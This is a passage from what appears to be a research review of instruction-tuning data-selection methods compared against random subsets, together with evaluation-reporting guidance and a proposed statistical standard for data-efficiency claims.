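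A further control in the same study suggests that the methods do detect something. Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any of the methods ranked in its top 10,000, then drew random subsets from the rest. Models trained on this "strict random" data did worse than all the others in most evaluations. The methods may therefore be better at recognising bad examples than at finding the best ones. (Removing the longest 10,000 responses also left the strict random sets with shorter ones, which may explain part of the result.)

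Xia and colleagues used much larger pools and no LLM judge. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million, and from the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B and averaged scores for reasoning, arithmetic, programming, knowledge and IFEval. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained on five different random subsets.

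Besides IFD, the comparison included LESS, a gradient method, and SelectIT, which has a model grade the examples and takes its confidence into account. A cross-entropy method picks the examples that the model predicts worst. For variety, DiverseEvol adds the examples least like those already chosen, while ZIP picks text that compresses poorly and is therefore less repetitive. The table shows how many points each method scored above or below the average random subset. The last row gives the lead that would be significant with five random subsets.

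| Training data | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | +0.1 | +3.2 | −0.6 | +2.2 |
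| Full dataset | +1.6 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Lead needed for significance | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

None of the six published methods significantly beat random selection in any of the four settings, and eight of their 24 results were significantly worse than random. Five of the 24 beat the best of the five random subsets. A sixth random subset would beat the other five one time in six, so chance alone would produce about four such results.

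Only a simple method that Xia and colleagues added themselves significantly beat random selection. It groups the examples by topic and takes the longest in each group. It worked for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2, and with 50,000 examples instead of 10,000, its leads for Llama 3 fell to 0.2 and 1.3 points.

At 50,000 examples, DiverseEvol and ZIP each had one significant win over random selection, both with Qwen2. Two significant wins among the 48 results at the two sizes is close to the 1.2 expected by chance. Still, both methods scored higher than random selection in all their Qwen2 tests, so selecting for variety may give a small real gain with that model.

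Xia and colleagues also ran a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of scores tends to rank above another. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, but they are much weaker evidence on whether selection helps than the five random subsets are, because the test seems to have pooled scores from all the benchmarks. (Pooling the scores for DiverseEvol with Qwen2 on OpenHermes gives a p-value of about 0.39, close to the paper's 0.37.) Scores differ far more between benchmarks than between methods, with Qwen2 at about 83% on arithmetic and 36% on the strict version of IFEval. As a result, even a method that beat random selection by 10 points on every benchmark would get a p-value of about 0.07 from such a test.

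The table also shows that the full dataset beat the average random subset in all four settings. Only one of the 24 selected subsets scored higher than the full dataset, by 0.01 points. On these benchmarks, 10,000 examples were generally not enough to match a large and varied dataset.

A fair objection is that Xia and colleagues did not test some methods in their intended form. DiverseEvol would have needed more than a terabyte of memory on OpenHermes, so they simplified it. LESS needs examples of the target task, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from the training dataset instead, which defeats most of the method's purpose.

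### Methods that see examples of the target task

Ivison and colleagues tested LESS and similar methods as their designers intended, giving each method between 8 and 500 sample questions with answers from every benchmark, separate from the test questions. The team's own method, RDS+, runs each training example and sample question through the model and averages the model's internal activity for each, giving later words more weight. It then cycles through the sample questions, each time picking the most similar training example not yet chosen.

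Selecting 10,000 examples from the full pool of 5.8 million, RDS+ averaged 50.5 over seven benchmarks, against 40.7 for purely random data and 41.1 for balanced random data. This lead of 9 or 10 points is the largest for any method in these replications, but three details make it less impressive:

- The team selected a separate subset and trained a separate model for each benchmark, so 50.5 is the average score of seven specialists.
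- More than half of the lead over purely random data comes from AlpacaEval, the only judged benchmark, where RDS+ scored 53.5 and random data 15.1. On the other six benchmarks, the average lead is 5.0 points.
- The random scores are averages of three runs, each with a new subset, while the scores for RDS+ and the other methods come from single runs.

A fairer test is to choose one dataset for all seven benchmarks. With 326,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 50.9 and balanced random data averaged 47.5. On AlpacaEval the lead was 2.4 points, about one standard error on the 755 questions used. More than half of the overall lead came from arithmetic, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and random data scored 21.8, a gap far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Only one of the other five methods beat balanced random data, and it also selects examples by their similarity to the sample questions.

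Training on all 5.8 million examples gave almost the same average score as training on the 326,000 that RDS+ chose (50.8 against 50.9). RDS+ did better than the full pool only when it selected more than a million examples. This supports a version of the data-efficiency claim, but 326,000 examples is about 30 times the size of the training sets in most of the original papers.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work with three training runs for every method, including random selection. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 200,000, trained Llama-2-7B on them and tested it on five benchmarks with exact answers. They left out AlpacaEval because judging so many models would have cost too much. LESS did best on three benchmarks and RDS+ did best on arithmetic. On programming, random data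 was competitive at the larger sizes. Random data generally did worse than the targeted methods at small sizes but caught up as the subsets grew.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Under some strong assumptions, they prove an upper limit on how much worse a random subset can be than the subset most similar to the target task. The main part of the limit that depends on the number of examples $B$ is proportional to

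$$B^{-1/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation of each example. The limit therefore falls as the subset grows. But the LESS features have 8,192 dimensions, and going from 500 examples to 10,000 then reduces this term by only 0.04%. The formula can hardly explain why random data caught up so quickly. A simpler explanation is that a targeted method takes the most relevant examples first and has to settle for less relevant ones later.

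On one benchmark, the unmodified Qwen3-4B did better than every fine-tuned version, so training on either selected or random data made the model worse there. Comparing only selected with random data would not have shown this.

Two other studies support the view that selection can work when the target is clear. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that models trained on about 8,000 selected examples predicted the target data better than models trained on randomly selected ones, with gains sometimes as large as those from doubling the amount of data. The gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) studies training that teaches models to handle longer inputs. Its best method beat random documents by 4.59 points on one benchmark and 3.33 on another. Over three runs, the standard deviations were at most 0.27 and 0.16 points,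 so training noise can't explain these gaps. The ranking of some weaker methods changed when the number of runs increased from one to three.

### When the benchmarks disagree

A method can beat random data on one benchmark and score far below it on another. In Ivison and colleagues' smaller pool of 200,000 examples, IFD scored 45.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.4 for purely random data and 33.2 for balanced random data. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage of text, IFD scored 57.9 and purely random data scored 83.5.

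The contrast was even sharper when the team chose one dataset for all the benchmarks. The table includes a version of RDS+ that used questions from Arena-Hard instead of samples from the seven benchmarks. The models trained on the Tulu 2 pool started from Llama 2 7B, and those trained on the Tulu 3 pool started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pool and number of examples | Selection | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | Average of seven |
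|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 326,000 | Balanced random | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| Tulu 2, 326,000 | IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Tulu 2, 326,000 | RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |
| Tulu 2, 326,000 | RDS+, Arena-Hard questions | 59.4 | 81.3 | 50.4 |
| Tulu 3, 939,000 | Balanced random | 72.4 | 87.4 | 74.7 |
| Tulu 3, 939,000 | RDS+ | 80.2 | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| Tulu 3, 939,000 | RDS+, Arena-Hard questions | 84.5 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

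On the Tulu 2 pool, IFD's average is almost 12 points below random selection's, but it would look like a clear success if tested only on AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues attribute its AlpacaEval score to its tendency to select data from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, because training on text from GPT models tends to raise that score. SQuAD's scoring program penalises correct answers for being wordy, so style may explain some of the collapse on SQuAD.

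The Arena-Hard rows show that the same method can also perform differently on another pool. When RDS+ selected data from the Tulu 2 pool using questions from a different benchmark, its average score barely fell, which Ivison and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises to new tasks. With the Tulu 3 pool, its average fell by nearly nine points, to well below that of random data, although its AlpacaEval score was the highest of all.

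Diddee and Ippolito found a similar conflict between AlpacaEval and IFEval, which uses programs to check answers. For the selected-data models, results on the two benchmarks were weakly correlated at 1,000 examples, and the correlation was close to negative at 10,000. Random data came last on MMLU alone for every dataset, but was competitive on an average of seven multiple-choice tests. The MMLU differences were tiny. At 1,000 examples, the selected-data models all scored between about 34% and 35%, and guessing gives 25%.

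On LLMBar, which here tests whether the fine-tuned model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction, models trained on the full dataset consistently beat those trained on selected or random data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* also reports that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval but lost to it on a set of reasoning tasks. So which method is "best" depends partly on the test a paper uses, and length bias is one likely reason.

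### What selection costs

Much of the appeal of a small dataset is that training on it is cheap. But most methods have to examine every example in the pool before they can reject any. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of selection on rented hardware and compared it with the cost of training LLaMA-7B on everything:

| Dataset | AlpaGasus grades | IFD | DEITA | Training on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
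| Dolly, 15,000 examples | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Evol-Instruct, about 200,000 | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

Selecting data with IFD cost more than training on the full dataset for all four datasets, and selecting with DEITA cost more for three. AlpaGasus grading was cheaper, but training on the 10,000 examples chosen from Alpaca brought the total to $15.66, compared with $15.60 for training on all of Alpaca. Random selection and sorting by length cost almost nothing.

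These sums are small, and a team can spread them over many training runs if it reuses its selection. But the cost grows with the size of the pool. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight high-end GPUs for each DiverseEvol selection. They abandoned another method, NUGGETS, because it would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 such GPUs.

Ivison and colleagues estimate computing costs with a formula that makes scoring an example a third as expensive as training on it. Scoring a pool of $P$ examples and then training on $D$ of them therefore costs as much as training on

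$$\frac{P}{3} + D$$

random examples. To choose 10,000 examples from 5.8 million, RDS+ uses about as much computing power as training on 1.9 million random ones. To choose 326,000, the scoring still costs about six times as much as the training. At around this size, Ivison and colleagues found, RDS+ begins to give better results than random selection for the same total amount of computing. It would pay off sooner with a smaller model doing the scoring, which worked nearly as well in their tests.

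Selecting data with RDS+ and training on it takes less computing power than training on the whole pool at any of these sizes. With 326,000 examples, selection and training together take about 39% of the computing power needed to train on all 5.8 million. So whether selection saves computing power depends on what the team would otherwise have done.

### Preference data

Direct replications are scarcer for preference data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in a related setting, online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. A selection method can reduce labelling by sending the judge only the most useful pairs. The paper's method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large gap in implicit reward. Qi and colleagues also select by this gap, but they prefer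 small ones.

They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The selection method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random pairs consistently gave higher win rates, but the selected pairs did less damage to the models' general abilities.

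Selection did help the least stable model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs and one of the judges, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs. With selected pairs, it rose by 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to occasional runs in which the model collapses, which selection seems to have prevented. Someone looking only at win rates could have missed the problem, because with the weakest judge some models won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on the standard benchmarks.

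This study doesn't rule out benefits from choosing a subset of an existing preference dataset. It tested one method on a model's own fresh answers, which may all be about equally informative, whereas a fixed dataset can contain mistakes. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets. In four of them, a separate reward model agreed with the stated preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements will be the reward model's errors, but careful filtering could plausibly help.

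Djuhera and colleagues used these ratings, along with ratings of the prompts, to build UltraMix, a mixture drawn from all five datasets. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, none of which needs an LLM judge, UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points with all eight models they tried.

This is good evidence that UltraMix is a better dataset, but weaker evidence that selecting data helps. UltraMix contains pairs that TuluDPO lacks, and the main comparison doesn't include a random mixture of the same size from the same five sources. The team also revised its recipe twice after seeing the benchmark results. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO with six of the eight models, each time by less than a point. A random mixture would show how much of the final gain came from combining five sources, and new benchmarks would show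 how much came from adjusting the recipe to the old ones.

### Where the studies agree and clash

The table summarises the replications and the two studies of preference data. "Runs" counts training runs per configuration.

| Study | What it tested | Runs | Benchmarks | Result against random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diddee and Ippolito | Four general methods, four datasets, LLaMA-7B | 3 for random | AlpacaEval (300 items), IFEval, LLMBar, multiple choice | Only DEITA always won on AlpacaEval |
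| Xia and colleagues | Six methods, two large pools, two models | 5 for random, 1 for others | Five, no LLM judge | No significant wins with 10,000 examples |
| Ivison and colleagues | Seven methods, pools of up to 5.8 million | 3 for random, 1 for others | Seven, including AlpacaEval | RDS+ won; most others lost on the largest pool |
| Nayak and colleagues | Targeted methods, 500 to 10,000 examples | 3 for all | Five, no LLM judge | Targeted methods won at small sizes, less so at larger ones |
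| *TRIM* | Removing duplicates, adding variety | Not stated | Perplexity | No gain |
| Oh and colleagues | One method for online DPO, four models | Several | Win rates and seven standard benchmarks | No consistent gain, but fewer collapses |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Curated mixture of five preference datasets, eight models | One score per model | 14, no LLM judge | Not in the main comparison |

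The studies that include general-purpose methods all found that most of them have no reliable advantage over random data. Three of these studies tested IFD, using different data pools and models. Its results were inconsistent in the first and clearly worse than random on average in the other two, despite its high AlpacaEval scores.

The results for LESS seem to conflict. It was among the best methods in Nayak and colleagues' study but often did worse than random selection in Xia and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that only Nayak and colleagues gave it examples of the target tasks. It is harder to explain why Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ better than LESS on average while Nayak and colleagues found the opposite on most tasks, even though both used the same base model and nearly the same data pool. The two studies used partly different benchmarks, and one ran each method only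 once. A newer comparison, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), introduces two methods that beat RDS+, one in seven of eight settings and the other in all eight, so RDS+ may not be the best choice either.

The studies also differ on whether a small random subset can beat the full dataset. It often did in Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, but in Xia and colleagues' the full dataset always beat the average random subset. Jiang and colleagues used the same LLaMA-7B base model as Diddee and Ippolito, but their models trained on random subsets always lost to the official Alpaca model, whereas Diddee and Ippolito trained their own full-data models. Differences in training and benchmarks could easily explain these conflicting results, so a random-data control is only informative if the same team trains the selected-data, random-data and full-data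 models.

DEITA has the best record of the general-purpose methods, but that record comes from one study with an old base model and 300 judged questions. Xia and colleagues left out methods that need a stronger model to grade the data, because these are expensive on large pools, and Ivison and colleagues did not include DEITA either. Its advantage over random data still needs to be tested on a large pool with a newer model.

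## What papers report, and what a sound report would contain

A new test of DEITA would settle little if the team published only two average scores, as many teams do. Conference rules allow this, and the guidance that governments began to publish in 2026 covers only part of what a reader needs.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then removed off-topic articles. Twenty-nine specialists checked the remaining 522 by hand, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

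Only 16.0% of these papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A badly chosen test would presumably still count, so the share with sound statistics is probably lower. The coding also contains errors. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about three times in four. The true figure could easily be well above or below 16%, but probably fewer than half of the papers used either method.

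About 17% of the papers used an LLM judge for at least some of the scoring. There seems to be no count of how many judge-based papers report uncertainty, or of how many data-selection papers do, which use benchmarks rather than introduce them. The examples covered so far range from confidence intervals in part of the LIMA study to single runs by Deng and colleagues.

Software may be part of the problem. Arawjo notes that two industry tools for testing language models, Weave and promptfoo, offer no measure of uncertainty, and that ChainForge, an earlier tool Arawjo worked on, drew bar charts without error bars. Researchers correct a judge with a sample of human labels even less often. Arawjo searched the full text of the ACM's computing library for "prediction-powered inference", one method for doing this, and found only ten results.

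### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every paper. One question is whether the paper reports correctly defined error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors who answer "Yes" should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain how they calculated them and which source of variation they cover, such as the random starting weights or the split between training and test data.

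Authors may also answer "No" and give a reason, as Deng and colleagues did for BeeS. Under the instructions, the cost of computation is one example of an acceptable reason, and a "No" is generally not grounds for rejection.

This leniency is reasonable for experiments that cost millions of dollars, which a strict rule would keep out of the conference. But a team whose training run takes 14 minutes can use the same excuse. Authors can also answer "Yes" with error bars that cover only the choice of test questions. A modest improvement would be to require authors who cite cost to state what one more run would have cost.

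### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The practices it recommends are voluntary, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes them as preliminary. NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals, and to consider publishing item-level results. It names two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test questions.

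Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) accepts that division but argues that running each task several times should be a basic requirement. NIST had treated the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times with the same finished model, so "run" here doesn't mean what it means in a paper about training.

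A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population but is too large for the fixed benchmark, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Keller and colleagues also fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions.

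The regression also shows whether extra questions or extra attempts would help more. In *New Report*, NIST's summary of this work, a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of problems. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables, and more between attempts at the same question on formal logic problems. Extra questions would therefore help relatively more with the table problems, and extra attempts with the logic problems.

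The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) proposes that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals, and that evaluators who use an LLM judge disclose its version, its prompt, and how far people checked its verdicts. NAAIMES, a ten-member network that includes Canada and the United States, issued joint advice the same month. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, running several trials per question, and comparing the judge with human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping full logs of the answers and the judge's output.

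None of this advice covers retraining a model with another seed. The institutes wrote it for people who test finished models. A company deciding whether to buy a model, for example, doesn't need to know how a second training run would have turned out. A paper could follow all of this advice and still base a claim about datasets on two training runs.

### Where the advice conflicts

The Canadian institute gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100, and infers from their overlapping confidence intervals that there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. That conclusion is right for those scores, but checking for overlap can miss real differences. For example, if two models score 83 and 91 on the same 100 questions, their intervals are 74% to 89% and 84% to 95%, which overlap. But if the higher-scoring model got ten questions right that the other missed, and missed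 two that the other got right, a paired test gives p = 0.04.

The advice on human checks is vaguer. The Canadian institute suggests that spot checks can catch and correct a judge's systematic errors. A spot check can reveal an absurd verdict, but it measures a small bias poorly. With 36% ties and the correlation between judge and human scores that Arawjo considers worthwhile ($\rho^2 = 0.4$), 20 human labels would measure the judge's bias only to within about 15 percentage points either way. NAAIMES suggests computing the agreement between raters and mentions prediction-powered inference as an optional correction, whereas Arawjo considers the correction essential. Neither NAAIMES nor the Canadian institute says how many labels to collect.

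NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on only part of the benchmark, 70–80% of the questions as a rule of thumb, and report results only on the rest, which they have not looked at. The principle is sound, and the network calls ignoring it one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But holding out 20–30% of AlpacaEval would leave only 161 to 242 questions for the final test, and the smallest win rate that a head-to-head test could reliably detect would rise from about 54% to between 57% and 59%. It makes more sense to choose the selection method and subset size on a different benchmark and keep all 805 AlpacaEval questions for the final test.

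Finally, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to hold back a large part of their test data, because published questions end up in the training data of later models. Holding data back conflicts with releasing everything so that others can check it. The conflict hardly arises for most data-efficiency claims, since AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the other benchmarks are already public.

### A standard for data-efficiency claims

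No existing guide covers both the training and the judging. The standard below combines the official advice with the experiments described in earlier sections. Its requirements for training are:

- Train each condition with several seeds, ideally five, and publish every run's score. A single run of each compares two models, not two datasets. Individual scores also let readers see whether one collapsed run produced the whole gap.
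- Include a random-data model, and draw a new random subset of the same size for each of its runs. Without this control, the benefit of training on less data looks like a benefit of selection. If the selected responses are unusually long, add a random subset with matching lengths.
- Tune the settings of the full-data model as carefully as those of the others. A number of passes that suits 1,000 examples may be wrong for 52,000, and a badly trained full-data model is easy to beat. The report should list the settings tried for each condition.

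For the judging:

- Show the judge every pair of answers in both orders and average the results, to cancel its preference for a position. Further repeats are optional.
- Name the exact version of the judge, its prompt and the dates of use, and score all the models with that version. Confirm the result with a second judge from another developer, because judges can disagree about which of two similar models is better.
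- Have people compare about 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers from the selected-data and full-data models, without knowing which model wrote which. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that judge-based rankings become much less accurate when models perform similarly, as two fine-tunes of one base model usually do. Under the assumptions above, 200 labels would reliably reveal a judge bias of about 7 points.
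- Report exactly scored benchmarks next to the judged ones. Selected data has often raised judged scores while lowering scores on arithmetic or IFEval, and a reader needs to see both.

For the results:

- Give the paired difference between the models with an interval, and state whether the interval covers the training runs, the questions or both.
- Give the difference in points and both original scores beside any relative percentage. For head-to-head tests, add the numbers of wins, ties and losses.
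- List every selection method, subset size and checkpoint tried. Messing warns that developers can optimise a model against measurement noise instead of improving it, and choosing the best of many subsets can do the same by accident. Writing down the plan beforehand, which NAAIMES considers best practice, makes this harder.
- Release the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, so that others can run a paired test. Fifteen models' answers to AlpacaEval would take up only about 12 megabytes at 1,000 characters per answer.

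Bean and colleagues do not expect every paper to satisfy every item on their checklist. They suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix and explaining each skipped item, which would work here too.

### A budget for one claim

Suppose a team wants to test whether 9,000 selected Alpaca examples beat the full dataset. It trains selected-data, random-data and full-data models with five seeds each, has all 15 models answer AlpacaEval's 805 questions, and has the judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer in both orders. That takes

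$$3 \times 5 \times 805 \times 2 = 24{,}150$$

verdicts, compared with 4,830 if the team trains each model once.

At AlpaGasus's training times, the 15 runs would take nine hours on the same hardware. Tuning would add almost 11 hours if six settings were each tried once per condition. If each verdict uses about 1,200 input tokens for the question, the two answers and the instructions, the judging needs about 29 million tokens. A second judge would double this, or add about 12 million tokens (9,660 verdicts) if used on only two runs per condition. The 200 human comparisons would take about 17 hours at five minutes each, and may well be the most expensive part.

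To see whether five seeds are the best use of the money, we can put numbers into the variance sum. For a difference between two conditions with $N$ questions and $R$ runs each,

$$\text{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{N R A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{N R A J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

where $A$ is the number of answers each model gives to a question and $J$ is the number of times the judge compares each answer in both orders. Every new training run also produces new answers and verdicts, so extra runs reduce three of the four terms.

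If two models each win about 20% of the time against the reference and their results correlate at 0.5, the paired difference has a variance of 0.16 per question. This example assumes that half of that variance is item noise, 30% comes from answer sampling and 20% from the judge. With 805 questions and one run per model, these sources add 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 squared percentage points to the variance of the difference in win rate. If retraining shifts each model's score by 1 point, variation between runs adds another 2.0. The table starts from that design and shows what the team gains from five times as many verdicts.

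| Design | Verdicts | Item + answer + judge + run | Standard error, points | Detectable difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 805 questions | 4,830 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 2.0 = 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Judge each answer five times | 24,150 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.08 + 2.0 = 3.7 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Sample five answers per question | 24,150 | 1.0 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 2.0 = 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Use 4,025 questions | 24,150 | 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 2.0 = 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
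| Train each model five times | 24,150 | 1.0 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

Repeated judging barely helps here, since even unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error from 2.0 to 1.9 points. Five training runs help most, but they need five times as much training. The detectable difference would also be slightly larger than 3.5 points, because the team has to estimate the variation from only a few runs.

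For the same number of verdicts, extra questions and extra runs reduce answer and judge noise equally, so the choice between them depends on the run term and the item term. Extra runs help more when the run term is larger. If retraining shifts each model's score by 1 point, that happens above about 400 questions. If it shifts scores by only half a point, the threshold rises to about 1,600, and the team should add another benchmark before adding seeds. On Vicuna's 80 questions the item term is 10, so adding questions comes first under any plausible assumption.

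The balance between item noise and run noise also changes as the team adds runs. After five runs, item noise accounts for 1.0 of the remaining variance of 1.6. Doubling the number of questions would then reduce the standard error to 1.0 point, while doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 1.1 and require 15 more models.

The split between item, answer and judge noise is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Even if all the variance per question were item noise, the item term would be 2.0, the same as the run term, and extra runs would help as much as extra questions. The conclusion depends more on the 1-point figure for retraining, which is another reason for teams to publish the scores of individual runs.

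The interval is then fairly simple to calculate. For each question, the team averages the difference between two conditions over the five runs, then calculates a standard error from the 805 averages. It also calculates a standard error from the five overall scores in each condition. In this example, the two standard errors would be about 1.1 and 0.8 points. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard error of about 1.3 points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both standard errors include some answer and judge noise, but overstating it is safer than understating it.

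### Objections to the standard

Small laboratories may be unable to afford five seeds for a larger model or dataset. But many data-selection studies already involve training dozens of models to compare settings and subset sizes. Some of those runs could be used to repeat the main comparison without adding to the total number of runs, though this would leave less evidence on how widely the method works.

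Another complaint is that researchers apply significance tests mechanically, announcing a discovery at p = 0.04 but not at p = 0.06, although the data are nearly the same. Arawjo shares some of this concern and designed evalstats to emphasise intervals and effect sizes, with p-values for those who need them. An interval from −0.3 to 4.3 points is more useful to a practitioner than "not significant", because it shows that the selected data probably does little harm and may help a good deal.

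Intervals are also the right way to support the claim that a subset "matches" the full dataset. The team should first decide how large a loss would be acceptable, say 2 points, and then check whether the interval excludes a larger one. If the two conditions in the example scored the same, the interval would run from about −2.5 to 2.5 points, so even 15 training runs and 24,150 verdicts would not be enough to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

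A team can explore with one seed and apply the full standard only to the comparison it wants to present as a finding. This addresses the strongest objection to strict standards, which is that they would slow down exploration. LIMA and AlpaGasus were useful because they suggested an unexpected idea, and researchers would try fewer ideas if each one required five seeds. Single runs are enough for deciding what to try next, but an abstract should not present the best of them as an established gain. If a team can't afford the full standard, its paper can still report the idea and call the result preliminary.

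### A version for a small budget

NAAIMES leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA, the network's French member, advises evaluators to decide what result would change the next step, start with a light test, and state the limitations. For a data-efficiency claim, the next step might be to adopt or drop the selection method.

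Several parts of the standard take almost no extra work. Any team can name the judge's version, report ties and original scores, list the subset sizes it tried, and release the models' answers and the judge's verdicts. It can also run IFEval and arithmetic tests, which don't need a judge. These parts come first because they let other people find mistakes and combine the results with later ones.

The next step is to repeat the training runs. Three selected-data runs, three random-data runs on different subsets and two full-data runs would take about four hours at AlpaGasus's training times. To reduce the judging, the team can show the answers to each question in only one order, chosen at random and kept the same for all eight models, so that a preference for the first answer affects them about equally. This requires 6,440 verdicts, a third more than judging one run per condition in both orders.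 Under the assumptions above, the standard error for the comparison between selected and full data would be about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for single runs and 1.3 for the full budget.

A second judge can score one run per condition, which adds 2,415 verdicts. Fifty human comparisons would reveal only a large judge bias, of about 14 points or more, but the people making them will also notice padding, wrong facts and answers that ignore the question.

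With only one run per condition, the team should describe its result as a difference between two models, and use an estimate of run-to-run variation from similar experiments to show how wide the interval would be. If the interval still includes zero by a wide margin even with a favourable estimate, the team should next do another run of the selected-data model.
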